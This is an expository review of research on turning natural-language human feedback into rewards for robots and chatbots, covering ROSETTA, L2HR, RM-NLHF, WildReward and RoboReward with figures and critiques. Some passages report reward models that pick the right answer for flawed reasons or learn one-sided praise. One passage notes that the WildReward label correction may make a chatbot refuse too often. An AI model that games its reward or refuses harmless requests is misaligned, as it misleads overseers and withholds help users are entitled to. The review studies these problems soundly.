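The advice takes a minute to read and makes a large difference, but it takes away some of the freedom that makes language attractive. Only the ban on mentioning the grey path is unavoidable. The other restrictions work around limits that the designers could remove. People are told not to compare attempts because the prompt contains only the latest one, but a program could easily add the others. They are told not to write "up, up, right" because the labels apply to squares and not to moves, but a language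 model that knows the starting square could work out which squares are meant. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also say that the method could extend to actions.

The group without advice may have done badly simply because its task description referred to a yellow circle, a star and a grey pathway without explaining that the agent couldn't see them. Adding one sentence saying so might have produced much of the improvement, without any rules about phrasing.

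Longer training has its own drawbacks, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) found for pairwise preferences in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An algorithm may assume that people prefer the path that collects more reward, or the path that shows better decisions. The researchers taught two groups of people to follow one rule each in a delivery game, and both groups followed their rule more closely than untrained people did.

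When the researchers tested the training in a different game, with ten people per group, the decision rule no longer had a measurable effect on people's choices. They suspect that calculating it had tired the participants out. Closer agreement with a rule also did not guarantee a better learned reward. In the original game, people trained to judge by collected reward followed the rule well, but the rewards learned from their answers were comparatively poor. Changing only the question, for example to "Which path reflects better decision-making?", had smaller effects but required no training.

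People who use chatbots receive no such training, and they give little feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89 per cent contain feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to giving feedback, including a lack of common ground between user and system. They then built an interface with six aids to overcome them. Twenty people tried both this interface and ChatGPT, and they gave better and more frequent feedback with the new interface.

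An interface can help users when they need it, without making them remember rules. The robot that Merker and colleagues tested does something similar when it names the feature it is unsure about, so people know what to address next. In the grid experiment, the program could highlight the squares that GPT-4o had labelled, so that the writer could correct a misreading before it affected the next path.

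### Prompts and missing context

Someone also has to write a system prompt for each environment. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues wrote separate ones for the grid, the arm and the cube, and they compare this to the work of writing a reward function by hand. The comparison is slightly unfair to their method, because one prompt serves every user and every target path in the same environment, while a hand-written reward serves only one goal. An object detector already finds and names the landmarks on the grid, but a person still has to explain what a state means.

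When a critique refers to something outside the prompt, the language model may guess a label instead of returning none. Returning none would be harmless, because the belief about the square would stay at 0.5. To see whether such guesses could be detected, the researchers gave the same critiques to five models and compared the labels. Labels that all five produced were right 84 per cent of the time, while labels that only one produced were right 43 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore suggest keeping only labels that most of the models agree on.

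The share of labels that came from at least three of the five models was 73.3 per cent with advice and 48.5 per cent without it, so a majority vote would discard about half of the labels from participants who received no advice. It would also not help the participant who told the agent to go back to its first attempt, because none of the five models had been given that attempt.

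## Reward functions written as code: ROSETTA (2025)

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had a language model label examples, then trained a reward model on the labels. A language model can also write the reward function itself, as a short program that takes positions and speeds from a simulator and returns a number. A person can then read the code to see what the robot will be rewarded for.

The approach dates from 2023. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues used language models to translate instructions into rewards rather than robot actions, because actions depend on the hardware and rarely appear in the models' training text. *Text2Reward* let the model write less constrained code that also rewards partial progress, and *Eureka* (2023) had the model improve its code over several rounds.

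In each round, Eureka's language model writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains an agent on each, scores the agents with a fitness function F, and returns the best program and its score to the language model. The designer supplies F, which measures success, such as the distance a robot has walked. A person who watches a robot and gives feedback in words, such as "slower, please", has no such function.

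*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that F is known. Here, F is the person's satisfaction with what the robot does next, and can change with every remark. The system has to produce a good reward from one remark, even if that remark changes the task or contradicts an earlier one.

### From a remark to a program

ROSETTA starts with a robot that can already do some task. A person watches a video of it and comments, and the system then works in four steps:

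1. **Grounding.** GPT-4o describes the video, using still frames and the recorded positions of the objects. It then rewrites the remark as a clear instruction and updates a one-sentence goal.
2. **Staging.** GPT-4o plans the reward as a series of stages, each with a single outcome, such as getting the ball into a corner of the bin.
3. **Coding.** Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, turns the plan into a program. It then answers a series of checking questions about geometry and reward design, and each round of corrections produces another variant of the program.
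4. **Choosing.** The system trains robots on up to three variants from each run. The person watches the results and picks a favourite, whose reward program becomes the starting point for the next remark.

Most of the interpretation happens in the grounding step. When one person said, "no, get it to the center," GPT-4o had to infer that "it" was the ball and "the center" was the centre of the target. The robot had already been trying to push the ball there, so the person was rejecting the attempt, not the goal. An earlier request to start further back still applied, though the person didn't repeat it.

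The checking questions deal with mistakes that language models often make in reward code. For example, a program may reward the robot only once an object has reached its destination, which gives the robot no guidance before then. The usual remedy is a term such as 1 − tanh(distance), which rises smoothly to 1 as the object gets closer. The code should also reward carrying an object only after the robot has grasped it.

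### The line that carries the guess

The table lists four remarks, paraphrased, that one person made about a robot pushing a ball. They show how the reward changes and how it can go wrong. A satisfaction score of 50 means the person liked the new video and the previous one equally.

| Remark | ROSETTA's new goal | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the ball as far right as you can | Push the ball as far right as possible | 87.5 |
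| Push it with the best spin you can | Push the ball to the goal with a spin | 75 |
| Maybe just rotate the ball with the gripper | Rotate the ball directly towards the goal | 50 |
| Stop pushing it to the goal and make it spin in place | Twist the gripper on top of the ball to spin it in place | 100 |

The third remark was unclear about whether the ball should still go anywhere, and ROSETTA interpreted it to mean that the ball should. This illustrative program uses the same interpretation and is a simplified version of a code fragment that Srivastava and colleagues print for a nearly identical remark, "Maybe it could just rotate the ball?"

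```
def reward(ball, goal):
    distance = norm(ball.position - goal)
    r = 1 - tanh(distance)
    moving = tanh(5 * ball.speed)
    r = r + tanh(ball.spin) * moving    # the guess
    return r
```

The marked line multiplies the reward for spinning by a term that depends on the ball's speed across the table. A ball that spins at 1 radian per second while rolling at 0.2 metres per second earns a bonus of 0.58. If it spins just as fast in place, which is what the person wanted, it earns no bonus. The fourth remark corrected this. Deleting the distance term and the factor `moving` would make the same correction in the illustrative program.

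Anyone who could read the program could have caught the mistake before training began. But the people who made the remarks saw only videos, and only the roboticists who rated the code for the study read it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary users would benefit from a readable reward. The grounded sentence might be more useful to them, since "rotate the ball directly towards the goal" contains the same mistake in plain English.

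A pragmatic listener would have given some probability to each reading of the third remark and perhaps chosen a motion that suited both. ROSETTA uses only one reading each time it runs. The person can choose from several videos, but variants from the same run share one grounded instruction, so they can all be based on the same misreading.

### How well it worked

Srivastava and colleagues recruited annotators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and collected 116 remarks in 35 sequences of two to four, each from a single annotator. They used five simulated scenes with a robot arm. In two of them the robot learned its movements from scratch, and in the other three it combined ready-made skills (pick, place and push) into longer tasks.

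| | Learned movements | Ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks | 80 | 36 |
| Success rate of the best policy (%) | 89.2 | 82.2 |
| Person more satisfied than before (%) | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| Expert rating: grounding | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| Expert rating: staging | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Expert rating: coding | 84.6 | 82.9 |

The success rate averaged 87 per cent, and people were more satisfied after 86 per cent of their remarks. This is a good result for remarks as loose as "Great job again! Red in the middle now." Over four successive remarks, the success rate fell from 94.6 to 78.1 per cent, but the share of people who were more satisfied hardly changed, from 90.0 to 89.5 per cent.

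The satisfaction figure compares the new video with the previous one, but the person had already picked the new video as the best of several. A household robot that showed its owner only one result would probably get a lower satisfaction figure.

A different weakness of the success rate is that ROSETTA writes the success test along with the reward, so a robot can pass the test and still do the wrong thing. People chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66 per cent of the time. In one case, a person wanted the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. They preferred a video of a weak push with a success rate of zero to videos in which the robot picked the ball up and put it in the right place.

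Srivastava and colleagues also multiply the three expert ratings into a single score, which they report as about 78 per cent for both kinds of task. Multiplying the averages in the table gives only 71 and 60 per cent. The published score leaves out remarks that the experts found difficult to interpret, which are also the remarks for which grounding matters most. Their omission probably explains much of the gap.

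When the researchers removed the grounding step, the satisfaction score for remarks that depended on context fell from 80 to 68. Removing the staging step lowered satisfaction by 22.2 per cent across all remarks. Yet the version without grounding seemed to do very well on success rate, so an evaluation based on success alone would have favoured it. According to the *ROSETTA* project page, the later steps often returned the old reward function when a remark was unclear, and the robot could already satisfy that function.

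ROSETTA also did better than Eureka and Text2Reward, except on remarks that only asked for a better attempt at the same task. The researchers gave each method one round, although Eureka and Text2Reward were built to refine a fixed goal over several rounds. Those two methods also couldn't change the test of success, so their low success rates on new goals are partly due to the experiment's set-up. Comparing satisfaction is fairer, because a person judged the videos directly.

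Policies trained in simulation and run on a real robot arm succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time after one remark about stacking cubes and 80.0 per cent after a second. These figures come from only four pairs of remarks.

### Limits on what people could say

Annotators were not supposed to ask for several complex goals at once or for anything that depended on earlier events, although Srivastava and colleagues describe the language as unconstrained. To reward "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down", the program would have to check whether the pause had already happened, but its input is only the current state, or the current and previous states in the longer tasks. The most successful robots given this instruction reached the right height and stayed there.

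The grounding prompt also includes the statement that people never refer to anything outside the video. This helps when somebody calls a cube a "block", but it doesn't allow for remarks about things that aren't present. If a person said "never do that near a candle" about a scene without candles, GPT-4o would have to match "candle" to something in the scene.

### Separating what to do from how to do it

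*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty with history. In its example, a robot carries apples and eggs to a sink, and its user wants it to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool while it fetches or carries an egg. An ordinary reward r(s, a) can't express "alternate" if the state doesn't record what the robot delivered last.

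Their method, L2HR, has a language model write two reward functions:

- r_H(previous subtask, state, next subtask) rewards the choice of what to do next.
- r_L(state, current subtask, action) rewards the way the robot does it.

For alternation, r_H only has to check whether the next object differs from the previous one. For the stool, r_L can apply a penalty throughout any subtask that involves an egg. The method adds these to the existing rewards for finishing each subtask and the whole task, so a robot can't earn a high total reward just by avoiding the stool.

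GPT-4o writes eight candidate reward functions at a time. The system discards any that don't run or that use variables the simulator lacks, trains policies on the rest, and keeps the policies that still complete the task. Unlike Eureka, it does not use a fitness function to choose among them. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also followed the user's wishes as well as possible, according to hand-written true rewards.

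| Task | User's wishes | One reward (%) | Two rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type before starting another; avoid hazards while carrying | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| Moving apples and eggs | Alternate; avoid the stool when handling eggs | 0 | 62.5 |
| Making a salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10.0 | 92.9 |

The percentages come from few policies (10.0 per cent is one in ten), but the differences are large. Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and salad tasks agreed with the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the chopping order at 4.47 with two rewards and 1.70 with one. Their ratings for avoiding hazards were similar with one reward and with two, as one would expect, because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something.

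Qian and colleagues prove that two levels can express wishes that one level cannot. However, the proof depends on what the state contains, because a designer who added the current and previous subtasks to it could write the same rules as a single reward. The salad task is therefore the more interesting result. A single reward could already express the chopping order there, but it was much harder for GPT-4o to write because it had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion.

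The prompts also gave L2HR an advantage by listing what the user wanted done separately from how they wanted it done, while the single-reward version received one combined description. Real users would mix the two, as ROSETTA's annotators did, so a complete system would need a step that separates them.

### Choosing the terms before the weights

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, present a slower way to turn a description into a reward that doesn't require a language model. They first list a task's objectives and ask why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, so the reward should include trip duration and not traffic. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take a long detour on empty roads.

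This is a useful criticism of staged rewards like ROSETTA's, which specify how the robot should reach an outcome as well as which outcome to reach. Stages make learning easier, but the robot may earn a stage's reward in a way nobody intended.

The next step removes redundant variables. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which variables cause which others. A variable needs no term of its own if the reward already covers all of its direct causes. Each variable has a weight, such as the difficulty of measuring it, and the method finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers everything of interest. They prove that finding this set is equivalent to a standard network flow problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

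However, a linear reward with terms for a variable's causes can't always capture the value of the variable itself. For example, trip duration is route length divided by average speed, so no weighted sum of length and speed gives every minute the same value. A designer would have to notice this and keep duration as a term.

Finally, the method finds the weights by asking a person to compare made-up outcomes. Suppose the reward has two terms, time saved and money saved, both with positive weights. Only the ratio of the weights affects which outcome is better, so a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees can represent them. A well-chosen question halves the range, and seven answers narrow it to 0.7 degrees. With n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ increases with n and with the precision required.

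Shi and Knox present this as a way to keep the answers from conflicting, but it works only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the true angle is 30 degrees, and the first question divides the range at 45. If the person answers it wrongly, the method discards every angle below 45 degrees. Later correct answers bring the estimate down to 45 but no lower, so the car values money relative to time 1.7 times as highly as it should. The method never detects the error because it doesn't ask about weights it has ruled out. A learner that used the Boltzmann rule would have allowed for a mistake.

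The paper proves theorems about computing time and the number of questions. It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether non-experts can list objectives and causes well enough for the method to work.

### Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that feedback turned into reward code must compile, run and reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two, but a program that passes may still contain the wrong numbers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot using the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and height). But the reward penalized the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in the task. The paper's method treats such code as a first draft and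 adds a correction learned from pairwise preferences.

A sensible line of code can fail because of the rest of the reward function. When a person told ROSETTA's robot to slow down, the new code subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the ball moved faster than 2 centimetres per second. Suppose the rest of the reward is 1 − tanh(5 × distance), with distance in metres, added every tenth of a second for ten seconds, and the ball starts 30 centimetres from its target. At 2 centimetres per second, the ball doesn't reach the target in time, and the total reward is about 27. At 30 centimetres per second, it arrives after one second, and the total is about 90 even though the penalty applies ten times. The robot therefore rushes. Moving even faster would reduce the total penalty, because the penalty would apply for a shorter time.

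ROSETTA's prompts call for a fixed penalty like this one because a penalty that grew with speed might stop the robot from moving at all. Either kind of penalty can be right, depending on the distance and the time available. Somebody has to calculate the totals or watch the trained robot to tell which is right, because reading the program is not enough.

Mistakes can also pass from one program to the next. In one ROSETTA sequence, the code for picking up an apple set the target 0.1 above the apple's centre, although the apple was only about 0.05 high. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck. The next program copied the offset. This time the robot kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough, and success and satisfaction were both zero.

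*R^2E* (2026), which gives language models different roles in improving reward code, could have the same problem. Its "Guardian" stabilizes the best program found so far while keeping its core logic, so if that program is based on a misreading of the request, the Guardian will keep the error.

Missing variables also cause failures. When Qian and colleagues asked for a single reward that depended on the last delivery, GPT-4o often invented a variable for it, and the program crashed. Some programs that did run guessed the last delivery from the robot's current location, which is worse because nothing signals the error. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that a reward can be precisely coded and still misaligned if the available variables leave out something important. For example, a reward can't penalize spilling coffee if the simulator doesn't track spills,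 even if the user asks for it.

These errors are hard to measure without knowing the true reward. Eureka needs a fitness function to choose its programs, and if the designer gets that function wrong, the search will favour programs that share the mistake. L2HR avoids this during training, but Qian and colleagues still needed hand-written rewards for their main results. *RDA* (2026) replaces the fitness function with a score for how well the trained agent's behaviour matches the instruction. This suits requests that nobody has turned into a formula, but it requires a judge that can watch the behaviour and understand the request. In ROSETTA, the judge was the person who made the request.

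## Written critiques of chatbot answers: Wang et al. (2026)

In the earlier cases, people commented on the actions of a robot or game character. Here the agent is a chatbot, and its actions are the words it writes. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a history question, so developers usually train a reward model on pairwise preferences and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. A recent type, the generative reward model, is a language model that reads a question and two answers, A and B, writes a critique comparing them, and then picks one. During training, it usually earns a reward only if it picks the answer people chose.

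In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can earn this reward half the time by guessing. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is better evidence of sound reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives the model an extra reward when its critique matches a person's critique of the same two answers.

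### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare several models' critiques with human ones, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one. When the models picked the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for RM-R1, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. The true rates may be lower, because a critique could fail to match by pointing out a real mistake that the annotator missed. On mathematics problems, correct answers hardly ever came with invalid reasoning.

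Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, each within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred answer B, as a human expert had. The expert gave four reasons, including that answer A was too long and left out the product's name. The o3 model identified three of them, while the smaller o3-mini identified none. o3-mini praised B's emoji and credited B for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without counting the characters.

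Training a model on choices alone can make its reasons worse. In the same paper, a model's critiques included 25.1 per cent of the human reasons before such training and 21.1 per cent after. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent, so the model seems to have learned to choose an answer and then praise it.

### Scoring a critique against a human one

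The human critiques come from a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words, and they were not allowed to use a language model.

In RM-NLHF, GPT-5 mini reads the human critique and the model's critique and lists the key arguments in each, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. The score is F1, as it was for the masks in *Masked IRL*, with precision counted over the model's arguments and recall over the human ones:

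F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The reward for a critique and choice is then

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- R = 0 if the choice is wrong,
- R = 1 + λ · R_process if the choice is right.

R_process is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what caused the French Revolution. Answer A lists economic crisis, inequality, Enlightenment ideas and war debts. Answer B gives Louis XVI's weakness as the main cause. The annotator preferred A because B was historically inaccurate. GPT-5 mini is instructed to count a serious factual mistake as the only key argument, so the model has one point to find. The first critique in the table comes from the paper, and the others are invented. They assume λ = 1.

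| Model's critique | Choice | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are accurate, but A is better structured | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B wrongly puts most of the blame on the king | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, and A covers more causes | A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| The same two points, and A is better organized | A | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B tells a livelier story | B | – | – | – | 0 |

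The fourth critique loses the extra reward because it makes too many points. This discourages padding. When Wang and colleagues used recall alone, the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. With F1, it eventually began repeating the same point, so they had GPT-5 mini give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

During training, the model writes eight critiques of each pair, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight pick A and only the choice is rewarded, each receives 1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. If identifying B's mistake is also rewarded and two of the eight do so, those two receive 2 while the average is 1.25, so the model learns to write more critiques like them.

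Wang and colleagues chose this comparison after testing alternatives on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49 per cent of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was correct, and 86 per cent of the time when it compared key arguments with the human critique. With so few examples, the true rate for the comparison could be from about 73 to 93 per cent, so a noticeable share of the rewards are wrong.

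### Pairs without a human critique

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the full training set have human critiques. For the others, a second model called MetaRM reads the question, both answers and the model's critique, and predicts the reward. If M is its prediction and the choice is right, the model earns

R′ = 1 + max(0, M − 1)

A prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6, and a prediction of 0.7 gives 1. A wrong choice still earns nothing.

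MetaRM learns from the pairs that have human critiques, where GPT-5 mini's comparison supplies the correct reward. Wang and colleagues update MetaRM at every step because the critiques change during training. A frozen version became less accurate over time, but in smaller experiments, updating MetaRM raised the final model's accuracy by less than one point. Using MetaRM at all made a bigger difference, since the model trained without it, with critiques rewarded only where a human one existed and choices alone rewarded elsewhere, did worse than if they had ignored critiques entirely.

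### What the critiques add

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks that test whether a model picks the better answer. RM-R1 and RRM are generative reward models trained from the same starting models on choices alone.

| Reward model | 7 billion parameters (%) | 32 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| RRM | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| RM-NLHF without the critique reward | 61.6 | – |
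| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 |

The paper reports an average of 64.8 for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4. The critique reward therefore adds just under 2 points, rather than the 3.2 points calculated from the published averages, though it helps on all seven benchmarks. The comparison with RM-R1 and RRM is less informative because those models were also trained on different data.

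Skywork-Reward, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a number without a critique, averaged 68.7 per cent, better than the smaller RM-NLHF model. The larger RM-NLHF model beat a conventional model with 70 billion parameters (71.8 per cent) and came close to GPT-5, which reached 74.6 per cent without special training.

To test the critiques more directly, Wang et al. told Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise answers by changing only what a critique called for. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, 87.2 per cent of programs worked after edits based on RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 82.3 per cent after edits based on critiques from a model trained on choices alone. The benchmark runs each program, so this result doesn't depend on how convincing the critiques sound.

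### Learning the annotators' habits

A model rewarded for agreeing with human critiques might learn only to sound like an annotator. Scoring arguments by their meaning instead of their wording reduces this risk. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a similar reward cut one-sided praise to 0.05 per cent of reasons and brought reasons based only on style back to about their original level. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, found that annotators themselves mentioned stylistic factors in only 5.9 per cent of their written explanations.

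However, people may not know what influenced them. Someone impressed by a long answer may write that it is more complete, and the model would learn to give that reason too. The 50-word limit also leaves room for only a few points. If a model finds three serious mistakes and the annotator mentioned only one, the model loses the extra reward, as with the fourth critique in the table.

Critiques also reflect the instructions annotators were given. HelpSteer3 annotators judging code had to consider whether it contained enough comments, so a model trained on their critiques will probably also judge code partly by its comments. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* offers some evidence that such priorities do not transfer well. Its training raised the share of human reasons the model found by 12.1 points on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing judged by other annotators. The change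 of subject may explain part of this difference.

### Attaching a critique to particular words

RM-NLHF turns a critique into a single reward. At Microsoft, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, instead attach each phrase of a critique to the words in the answer that it concerns. Their reward model writes a critique and lists good and poor passages. Each token (a word or part of a word) in a good passage gets a value δ of +1, each token in a poor passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. Training then changes the chatbot in the direction

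Σ δₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ)

where π(yₜ) is the probability the chatbot gave to token yₜ. This makes the good passages more likely and the poor ones less likely. A critique that praises the start of an answer and faults the end can therefore affect the two parts differently.

Text2Grad achieved an average success rate of 66.1 per cent on coding benchmarks, compared with 62.5 per cent for ordinary training on one score per answer. It also produced better summaries and answers to general questions. These results mostly show how well training on a language model's critiques works, because GPT-4o wrote most of the critiques used to train the reward model.

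Omissions are hard to handle this way because there are no words to mark. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The passages listed as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which may both be accurate. Training would then make the chatbot less likely to write these phrases, but wouldn't teach it what to add.

### Learning from what users type next

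Written critiques are expensive, but chatbot users often comment on answers without being asked. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use these comments to train a reward model called WildReward. (They are not the Peng and colleagues who reused the flight data.) The comments come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT models. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads each follow-up message and grades the answer before it.

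| Grade | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the answer | "You didn't answer my question." |
| 2 | Points out a mistake | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| None | Shows no clear opinion | "Okay, next question." |
| 3 | Builds on the answer with approval | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Expresses thanks or satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. Peng and colleagues don't assume that a user who moves on is satisfied, and they discard most neutral messages. They count a neutral message as positive only if it closely resembles one with positive feedback no more than two turns away. This added about 12,300 examples. Users who get what they want and close the window leave no follow-up, so their satisfaction is missing from the data.

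The grading instructions treat gratitude as clear satisfaction, so a habitual "thanks" can earn an answer the top grade. When a user's message is unclear, they also allow gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer directly, giving a good answer grade 3 and a poor one grade 1, so some grades reflect the language model's opinion rather than the user's.

From about 186,000 graded answers, WildReward learns the probability that an answer deserves more than each of the three lowest grades. Its score is

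R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Training on an answer with a grade of 2 raises the first probability and lowers the other two. This method doesn't require pairs of answers. The table compares the resulting model with two reward models trained on preference pairs.

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | WildReward, 8 billion | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion |
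|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard version | 69.7 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 62.9 | 70.2 |

WildReward's clearest advantage is on the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore length and style and choose the factually correct answer. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. WildReward is much weaker on RewardBench, although *HelpSteer3-Preference* criticizes that benchmark for formatting quirks that can reveal the right answer.

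The model also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. It rose to 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs.

Correcting a small number of labels can have a large effect. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels. In a version with 4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on dangerous requests, where refusing is right, from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered it on harmless requests from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent. The paper presents the correction as an improvement, and on balance it is, but a chatbot trained with this reward may refuse too often.

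### Complaints, praise and changed requests

How often users give feedback depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They counted rephrased questions and requests for more detail as feedback, many of which WildReward's cautious grader would presumably label neutral. Both teams found that praise was rare.

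The praise that does exist can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. WildReward's correction addresses complaints about proper refusals, but not praise for harmful answers.

A complaint can also mean that the request has changed. In an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. A language model judged that 47.9 per cent of the corrections and complaints in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 per cent of its decisions. The rest may be useful for learning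 what one user wants, but they would mislead a reward model meant for all users. Peng and colleagues removed complaints based on personal taste from one of their test sets, but describe no such step for the training data.

Attempts to train chatbots on this feedback have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or working from the original question alone. Training on the rewrites that used the complaint gave better scores in most tests on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but consistently worse scores on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed.

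Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect the judges are part of the problem. In their experiments with real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the issue in 89 per cent of cases when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it didn't. When only the answer written with the complaint fixed the issue, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred that answer just 34 per cent of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether an issue had been fixed. The check was much more reliable for errors the researchers had planted, but even there the judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6 per cent of the time.

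This also affects how to interpret RM-NLHF's results. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with it, four language models acting as judges chose that chatbot's answers 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for answers from a chatbot trained with the choice-only version. If judges overlook corrections, the real gain could be larger or smaller than it appears.

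## Judging video against a written goal: robot reward models of 2026

ROSETTA's reward programs get the positions of objects from a simulator, which isn't available in a real kitchen. Robot reward models instead use camera video. They are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images or video as input. Given a video of a robot arm and the sentence "Pull the drawer out", such a model returns a grade, a percentage of progress, or a verdict of success or failure.

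The sentence states the goal, so the model doesn't have to infer hidden preferences. Unlike in *Masked IRL*, no one provides a demonstration to clarify an ambiguous command. The model computes the reward separately for each scene, and reuses only a general ability to compare videos with sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues' reward model did this for coloured blocks in a grid world, and the models of 2026 attempt it for many robots and household tasks.

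### RoboReward: one grade per attempt

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model that watches a whole attempt and grades how it ends.

| Grade | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements are missing |
| 4 | Only one minor requirement is missing |
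| 5 | Every requirement is met |

They settled on grades after experiments in simulation. Robots trained on a model's progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on a model's success-or-failure verdicts did clearly worse. Five grades worked as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to assign consistently.

The main difficulty was finding failures to learn from. Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues treat all of these as successes. A model trained on them alone could give every video a 5. The researchers therefore made failures by pairing videos with different instructions, and by cutting videos short while keeping the original instruction. With the first method, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success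 for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also added RoboArena, a set of robot trials in which people had graded real successes and failures. They used the resulting 45,072 graded examples to train two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

On 2,831 test videos with new task descriptions, the larger version's grades were off by 0.67 on average. The same model was off by 0.89 before this training, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.91.

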